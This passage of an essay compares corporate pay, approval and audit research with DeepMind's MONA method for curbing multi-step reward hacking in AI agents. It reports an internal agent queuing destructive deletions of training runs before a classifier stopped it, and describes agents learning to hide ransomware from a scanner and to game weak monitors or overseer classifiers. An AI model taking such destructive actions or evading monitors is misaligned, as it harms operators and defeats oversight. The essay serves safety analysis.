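Each session contained six applications: four from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted and one that the lender had rejected. If the last two both count as bad loans, an officer who approved everything would earn 80 rupees under low-powered pay, nothing under high-powered pay and 120 under the origination bonus. An officer who approved only the four good loans would earn 100, 200 and 80. Careful officers would therefore earn 20 rupees more than officers who approved everything under low-powered pay, 200 more under high-powered pay and 40 less under the origination bonus.

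The officers mostly responded as these figures suggest:

| Scheme | Applications approved | Defaulting loans turned down | Bank's profit per approved loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-powered | 72% | 28% | $693 |
| High-powered | 69% | 39% | $801 |
| Origination bonus | 84% | 19% | $648 |

High-powered pay also made officers more thorough. In some sessions, opening each extra section of an application cost officers 3 rupees, and they spent an average of 3.2 rupees per application under high-powered pay and 2.0 under low-powered pay. After adjusting for other differences, Cole and colleagues estimated that high-powered pay raised the bank's profit by $149 to $176 per approved loan.

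Officers made the right decision about 64% of the time under both high-powered pay and the origination bonus, so the gain was narrower than it looks. With high-powered pay they turned down more bad loans but also slightly more good ones, and the bank profited because a default costs far more than a missed loan. Officers who earned the origination bonus didn't approve everything, even though that would have paid them most. Cole and colleagues think these officers held back because they cared about their careers and reputations.

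The officers also rated each applicant's credit risk, knowing that the rating didn't affect their pay. Those who earned the origination bonus gave ratings about 0.15 standard deviations more favourable. Cole and colleagues conclude that pay distorts how people perceive risk, which would be worrying for anyone who relies on honest forecasts. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference almost disappeared when they adjusted for which officer rated which loan.

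High-powered pay is more like the immediate reward in DeepMind's own loan task, where a decision earned +1 if it matched the label in the data, than the kind of reward MONA forbids. The borrowers had repaid or defaulted before the officers saw their applications, so no officer could affect the outcome or how it was recorded. MONA allows a reward like this, and the experiment shows that it can be very useful where it exists. The experiment can't show how approval compares, because no supervisor paid the officers for how sound their decisions looked. Adding a fourth scheme that paid them this way would be a good test.

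### Deferred pay and clawbacks

A real bank has to wait to find out whether a borrower will repay. To measure the effect of waiting, Cole and colleagues gave some officers the same payments 90 days later. This removed the extra effort that high-powered pay had produced. Officers who received high-powered pay immediately spent 1.2 rupees more per application on information than officers who received low-powered pay immediately. Those who received high-powered pay after 90 days spent about 0.5 rupees less than that low-powered group. The delay had no clear effect on the profit from their loans. It may have helped under the origination bonus by making quick approvals less tempting.

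Delay weakens incentives for people because they are impatient, short of money or unsure they will still have the job. These reasons don't apply to an AI agent, whose designers decide how much later rewards count. So the experiment is evidence that firms have trouble paying for distant results, but not that ordinary RL has the same trouble.

Firms can also take money back. Cole and colleagues imitated this by giving some officers 200 rupees at the start of a session and letting them lose it through bad decisions. These officers seemed to work a little harder, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. When Wells Fargo (2017) released the directors' findings, it announced that it was taking back another $28 million from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, and $47 million from Tolstedt. This brought the total for senior executives to more than $180 million, but the bank's investigators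 had first reported the problem years earlier.

MONA rules out clawbacks, which change the reward for an old decision once its consequences are known. If a plan turns out badly, the designers can still stop using the agent, or correct the overseer's instructions and retrain it. But if they trained many agents and kept the one with the best results, they would be selecting for results, and might keep an agent that had learned to corrupt the measurement.

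### Which failures MONA's rule would have stopped

A firm that followed MONA's rule would pay for each action straight away, based on an evaluator's forecast, and never revise the payment. Sorting the failures by DeepMind's two kinds of reward hacking is an inference, since none of the people who described the failures had AI in mind.

| Failure | Kind | Would MONA's rule have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
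| Inflating a project's projected value | Single-step | No, unless the evaluator saw through the forecast |
| Selling part of a plant in order to book a pipeline's projected revenue | Multi-step | Probably, unless the evaluator wanted the revenue booked |
| Understating a forecast to get an easy target | Multi-step | Yes, because reaching the target later would earn the forecast nothing |
| Holding back December's accounts until January | Multi-step | Yes, if each month was a separate step |
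| Opening an account that the customer didn't want | Single-step | Only if the evaluator checked with the customer |
| Moving money into an unwanted account | Multi-step if the account counted only once it held money | Not if each step also earned something by itself |

The worst failures on this list are mostly single-step. Inflating a forecast is the kind of cheating that MONA's reward encourages, and public works have a long record of overly favourable forecasts. MONA also doesn't guarantee that the immediate part of the reward is good. A designer could follow the rule exactly and still reward an agent for every account it opened.

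Enron is a problem for the idea that single-step cheating is mild, because one approved step there could be a $3 billion power plant. Keeping steps small is a better defence in software than in power plants, because a half-built plant is of little use. At Wells Fargo, each fraud was small, but employees repeated it so many times that the total harm was large.

The multi-step failures, apart from the pipeline, were fairly petty, but more dangerous schemes may have gone undiscovered. Investigators can find an unwanted account by asking the customer, while a patient scheme that works leaves much less evidence and may never become a scandal. An AI agent could also learn longer and stranger schemes than a branch banker would think of. The cases therefore give little reason to doubt that multi-step hacking could be worse in capable AI systems.

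Enron's developers also had two advantages that an agent trained with MONA would lack. First, they became rich from their deals and could leave before the losses appeared. Mark sold Enron shares for about $81 million. Second, they could choose whom to persuade. Enron recruited former officials and relatives of heads of state, and had American ambassadors and cabinet members press its case with foreign governments. Building such connections is a multi-step strategy, and MONA would not reward an agent for its later payoff. An agent in training also can't take a rejected plan to a more agreeable overseer, but its designers can create the same problem if they replace a strict overseer because the agent's scores are disappointing.

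## What approval costs an organisation, and when it is worth paying

A firm can lose by requiring approval even if nobody cheats, because workers have less reason to look for good ideas if their boss may overrule them. Mowshowitz thought society accepts very large losses from supervision, but he didn't measure them. Since the 1990s, economists have tried to work out when such losses arise, and a team in Pakistan has estimated the loss in money for one example.

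### A boss who knows more and a worker who tries less

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss with formal authority can overrule any proposal. But if she knows little about the projects, she does best to accept whatever a well-informed worker recommends, which gives the worker real authority. Their examples include a board and its managers, and an adviser and a student, the pair in Lindner's comparison.

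In their model, the possible projects all look alike at first, and some would be disastrous, so nobody picks one blindly. With probability E the boss learns what each project is worth, and with probability e the worker does. Each can raise their probability by working harder. If the boss learns the values, she chooses her favourite. If only the worker learns them, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, since she still expects to gain. If neither learns anything, no project goes ahead.

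The worker gets a private benefit b when his favourite is chosen, such as useful experience or an easier job. His research makes a difference only when the boss has learned nothing, so he works up to the point where

(1 − E)b = g′(e)

Here g(e) is the burden of his effort, and g′(e) is the added burden of a little more effort. As E rises, the left side shrinks and he does less research.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 0.8 and effort e lowers the worker's payoff by e²/2. His chance of learning the values is then 0.8 × (1 − E). The boss gets 100 from her own favourite and an average of 90 from his.

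| Chance that the boss learns the values | Chance that the worker does | Boss's average gain | Her gain if the worker's chance stayed at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 72 | 72 |
| 25% | 60% | 65.5 | 79 |
| 50% | 40% | 68 | 86 |
| 75% | 20% | 79.5 | 93 |

A boss who learns the values half the time gets 68, less than the 72 she would get if she knew nothing, even before subtracting the cost of her own research. She has to learn them more than about 61% of the time to get more than 72. The result depends on how well her interests match her subordinate's. If his favourite were worth only 60 to her, every increase in her knowledge would help.

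A boss who would gain by staying ignorant may find it hard to do so, because she has reason to look into the projects even if she has promised not to. Aghion and Tirole point out that having too many subordinates would make her promise credible, and in their model the best-run firm always overloads its bosses a little for this reason. The firm can also give workers formal authority. Aghion and Tirole expect this mostly for decisions that matter little to the boss and a lot to the worker, or where she can trust his choice.

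A boss who keeps authority can also miss out on information. The worker may know something that would make her research easier, but if he helps her, she is more likely to overrule him. If her favourite is worth half as much to him as his own, and he has a 60% chance of learning the values himself, he does better by keeping quiet.

### When checking encourages the worker

Managers can intervene in people's work without demotivating them. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) opens with the example of Apple under Steve Jobs, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before he approved one. Apple's designers often said that his interventions motivated them. He tended to keep the best features of a design and drop the worst, whereas managers at rival companies altered designs to save money.

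In Orzach and Quist's model, the worker looks for an idea and the boss then investigates it. Her research can lead her to reject an idea he wanted, but it can also save him from one that would have hurt them both. Suppose 60% of his ideas are worth 10 to each of them and the other 40% would leave the boss 5 worse off. She would approve an idea without checking, because she would gain 4 on average.

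If the worker would also lose 5 from the bad ideas, an unchecked idea is worth 4 to him on average and a fully checked one is worth 6, so her checking gives him more reason to look for ideas. If he would instead gain 5 from the ideas that hurt her, checking lowers an idea's value to him from 8 to 6, and he looks less hard. Orzach and Quist offer a model and an anecdote, not a measurement, but they show that Aghion and Tirole's result depends on the boss's knowledge replacing the worker's instead of adding to it.

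Neither model was about AI, so applying them to MONA is an inference. Aghion and Tirole's worker slackens because he dislikes effort and wants his own project to win. An agent trained with MONA need not have either motive. Training determines how hard it searches, and the overseer scores its proposal without replacing it with her own. So the last column of the table, where the worker's chance of success stays at 80%, is a better guess for an AI than the column before it.

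For an AI, the larger risk seems to be an overseer who knows too little. Suppose careful research raises the share of good proposals an agent makes from 50% to 80%. An overseer who can't tell good proposals from bad ones gives both the same average score, so the agent will learn to skip the research if there is even a small penalty for taking longer. If she can tell them apart, research raises the agent's average score by enough to outweigh a small penalty. Aghion and Tirole note a similar pattern in models of embezzlement and tax evasion, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and closer checking makes people behave better.

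An AI could still lose something like initiative if its overseer worked out her own plan and scored each step by how closely it matched that plan, because the AI would gain nothing by finding a better one. This is the drawback of the safest kind of approval on DeepMind's list. It comes from the standard the overseer applies, so telling her less would not remove it.

### The purchasing experiment in Punjab

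The clearest measurement of the cost of approval comes from government purchasing in Punjab, Pakistan. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021) reports an experiment there with about 600 procurement officers in 26 districts, who bought supplies such as paper and pens for public offices. Normally, the government's accounts office had to approve the paperwork before paying for a purchase.

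The team randomly gave some officers more autonomy. They could make more small purchases in cash without prior approval, and the accounts office could demand only certain documents from them. Other officers could earn bonuses for getting good value. A third group got both, and a fourth carried on as before.

Autonomy alone lowered prices by 9% without lowering quality. Prices fell more where the approver tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall, but they lowered prices where the approver did not cause delays. Both results would make sense if suppliers charge more when they expect to wait for payment. An officer offered a bonus could then do little about prices raised by the approver's delays.

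The cost of approval therefore depended a great deal on who gave it. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article on the policy lessons, concludes that checks before purchase probably do more harm than good in many places. It suggests giving officers more freedom and rigorously auditing their purchases afterwards. It also warns that the effects could change over time, since more autonomy might attract dishonest officers.

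Very little of this 9% would carry over to MONA. During training, the overseer scores actions that the agent has already taken, so she doesn't hold up a supplier's payment. After training, the agent need not wait for her at all. Slow approval does make training slower and more expensive. MONA's designers also can't copy the remedy in full, because they can't let an audit change the agent's reward.

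The experiment also tested approval in a setting where it adds little, because an auditor can compare the prices of paper and pens after they are bought. MONA's advocates have in mind work that has no such prices to compare.

### Approving without looking

Approval can also take very little time or effort because nobody is really checking the plan. Aghion and Tirole expect this to happen more often when the boss supervises many people or has to decide quickly.

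In *What do boards really do?* (2013), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied the minutes of eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. Boards disagreed with the chief executive only 2.5% of the time, and on 99% of issues they saw only one option. An earlier version, described in NBER's *What Do Boards Really Do?*, used a year of minutes from nine of these companies, covering 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings.

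The same minutes contain signs of scrutiny, even though these figures look like rubber-stamping. Boards asked for more information on 8% of issues and took some initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or did not vote with the chief executive. Boards forced out two of the four chief executives who left during the study, which Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach could not have learned from public information. They describe the boards as active monitors. State-controlled companies may differ from others, though the researchers found similar behaviour in interview studies, mostly of listed American companies.

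A low rate of refusal is also hard to interpret because people don't propose ideas they expect to be rejected. Suppose a chief executive has 100 ideas, and the board would reject 30 of them. If the chief executive foresees 28 of these rejections and drops those ideas, the board sees 72 proposals and rejects two, or about 3%, even though the need for its approval has stopped all 30. Aghion and Tirole give the same warning about measuring real authority by counting refusals.

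Similarly, if an agent late in its training nearly always gets high approval, it may have learned the overseer's standards, or the overseer may have no standards. Designers can find out which by slipping in proposals they know are bad.

Anthropic ran a test like this on people who supervise coding agents. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to take actions such as running a command. Most of these commands are probably harmless, so Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not for what.

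Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing human approval with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial setting, where a dangerous command may have seemed less alarming than on their own computers. But users' behaviour elsewhere fits the result. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

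When the agent presented a plan instead of a single command, users rejected 39% of the plans. They were evidently reading the plans and reacting to them, apparently more than they did with single commands. This is encouraging for the comparison with managers, because approving a plan is closer to what managers do. The rejection rate doesn't show that the users were right, since people reject plans for many reasons, including a change of mind about what they want.

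For MONA, Farquhar and colleagues want steps small enough that a single one can't do much harm, but smaller steps require many more judgements, and people stop paying attention when they have to make so many. A command also gives an overseer less information about its purpose than a plan does, which worsens the lack of context that Byrnes complains about. Designers might do better with somewhat larger steps that an overseer can understand, or with fewer steps that she scores carefully.

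They could also use an AI overseer, which doesn't get bored. Anthropic's classifier is some evidence that this can work, but Anthropic measured how well it blocked commands, not how well it would hold up as a source of reward. Training an agent to earn the classifier's approval would reward the agent for finding dangerous commands that the classifier misses, and it missed 11% of them. With outside help, Anthropic tested the classifier against deliberate attacks and then strengthened it, which lowered the share it missed from 12% to 7%. MONA training would put similar pressure on the classifier throughout, at least within single steps. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

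### When organisations judge conduct

If approval has these drawbacks, organisations should use it only where judging results would be worse. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), William Ouchi argued that the choice depends on how well an organisation can measure results and how well it understands the way work produces them.

| | Results are easy to measure | Results are hard to measure |
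|---|---|---|
| The work is well understood | Judge conduct or results (the Apollo space programme) | Judge conduct (a tin can factory) |
| The work is poorly understood | Judge results (a fashion boutique) | Rely on shared values (a research laboratory) |

A boutique's owner may not know what makes a good buyer of clothes, but she can judge her buyers by what sells. Managers in a tin can factory know which steps turn metal into cans, so they can check that workers follow them. Neither approach works well in a research laboratory, where Ouchi thought organisations rely on choosing people carefully and teaching them to care about the same things.

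MONA seems to belong with the tin can factory, because its designers expect poor measures of results and want steps that an overseer can understand. Farquhar and colleagues say the method is most valuable when people also don't trust their ability to judge an agent's steps, which sounds more like the laboratory, where judging conduct is supposed to fail. But the steps people doubt they can judge are the strange ones that ordinary RL might find, and MONA is meant to exclude these, much as a factory can forbid methods that its managers don't understand.

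Foresighted approval works only if the task can be done in steps that make sense to the overseer. Lindner hopes to use MONA to automate alignment research, but research was Ouchi's example of work that is hard to judge either by monitoring behaviour or by measuring output. An overseer may understand every step of a research project and still not know whether it will produce anything useful. In Ouchi's scheme, the designers would then have to rely partly on the agent having good aims, which they hoped to avoid.

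Canice Prendergast, who also wrote the model of yes-men, gives another reason for doubt. Standard theory predicts that firms will tie pay less closely to results when results depend more on luck, but studies of executives, sharecroppers and franchisees often don't find this. In *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002), he suggests that in a stable setting the boss knows what the worker should do, so she tells him and checks that he does it. In an uncertain setting she doesn't know, so she lets him decide and pays him by results. On this view, firms would judge a very capable AI doing unfamiliar work by its results.

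Aghion and Tirole describe nearly the reverse at General Electric in the 1980s. The company ran its mature businesses through budgets and bonuses, with little attention from head office. Head office was much more involved in newer, high-technology businesses such as aircraft engines and medical equipment, where uncertainty and novelty made it hard to design good bonuses. This is a single case, drawn from remarks by the historian Alfred Chandler. It suggests that uncertainty favours paying for results only while the firm can still measure them properly.

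Michael Raith's *Specific Knowledge and Performance Measurement* (2008) models a worker who knows things about the consequences of his actions that his boss doesn't. Paying him for what he does protects him from bad luck, but he has a reason to use his knowledge only if he is paid for results. It is generally best to base his pay on both.

Half of this argument doesn't apply to AI, because an agent doesn't need protection from bad luck, although noisy rewards can slow its training. The other half, the value of the agent's private knowledge, matters more as agents become more capable. Under Raith's model, there would therefore be more reason to judge an AI by its results than to judge a person that way. But the model leaves out an agent's ability to corrupt the results, which could reverse this conclusion. A firm that could trust its measurements would have little reason to use MONA.

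### The dispute over the alignment tax

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train their current systems with MONA. They thought the agents of the time were too weak and the stakes of their work too low. They recommended that developers first improve their monitoring and correct reward hacking as they found it.

Farquhar and colleagues also explain why this advice would stop applying. In one example, an agent learns to make money by computer and unexpectedly starts sending out ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. A simple scanner for malicious code would catch it. But if developers use the scanner's warnings as part of the reward in ordinary RL, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no reward unless the overseer thinks it is useful. They compare training against a weak monitor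 to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore made an exception even for current systems, saying that developers may already need MONA if they can't tolerate even rare disguised failures of some safety property and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. More generally, they warned against combining a monitor-like reward with full-length ordinary RL unless the developer can accept hidden reasoning.

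In the comments on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI safety*, a large funder's call for proposals, Rohin Shah and Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, disagreed over whether MONA is worth preparing for now. Roger suspected that work on small test problems would be useless by the time AI companies wanted the method for real products. Shah replied that companies could use it "basically immediately". His team had found MONA about as hard to run as ordinary RL, though defining approval had been less of a struggle for them than it would be for a real product. He saw no point in accepting MONA's alignment tax while methods with a smaller one worked well enough.

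Roger doubted that MONA would be worth the tax even later, with AI systems good enough to speed up safety research twentyfold. He guessed that these systems would not engage in long-term reward hacking that nobody could see. He would rather put the same effort into using weaker models where possible, or into AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from an AI that intends it. He said he would change his mind if the tax turned out to be tiny, or if there were decent evidence that MONA would prevent invisible hacking that could lead to catastrophe.

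Shah answered that people can measure the benefit of a fix without having noticed the problem. Ordinary RL might teach a coding agent to leave out error checks because the program then runs faster. When the program later fails, its owners assume that nobody can anticipate everything. If they then try MONA and the new agent's code has far fewer bugs, they have a reason to switch, even though they never noticed what the old agent was doing. Roger thought this was at least plausible, and more likely once such failures began to appear in real products.

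Shah added that a company that waits until trouble arises to try MONA will find that it works badly, because the company won't know how to give good approval. This seems inconsistent with his remark that companies could use the method immediately, unless he meant only that the training is easy. If so, the hard part of MONA is giving good approval, which resembles a manager's job.

The two men mostly disagreed about how likely hidden hacking is. Suppose MONA costs a company 10% of the value of an agent's work and would remove a 1% chance of a disaster. It is worth using if the disaster would cost more than ten times the value of that work. It is easy to believe that an agent running a power grid could cause a disaster that large, but absurd to expect it from one that books restaurants. If the chance is one in 100,000, the threshold rises to 10,000 times the value of the work. Nobody has measured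 either the loss in value or the chance of disaster for a realistic system.

One reason for waiting has weakened since 2025, because agents now do higher-stakes work. Anthropic says a Claude agent inside the company tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of processors. A classifier stopped it. But a check on single actions could catch this, so the incident strengthens the case for checking steps more than the case for myopic training.

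By late 2026 no developer appears to have said publicly that it trains its products with MONA. Heath worked only on the toy grid, and Lindner said that chatbot training resembles MONA, but not that any developer had decided to adopt the method. AI companies disclose little about how they train their models, so one could be using MONA without saying so. Roger suggested that more openness about training would help outsiders notice problems caused by long-term optimisation, but Shah doubted that companies could be open enough without harming their security and competitiveness.
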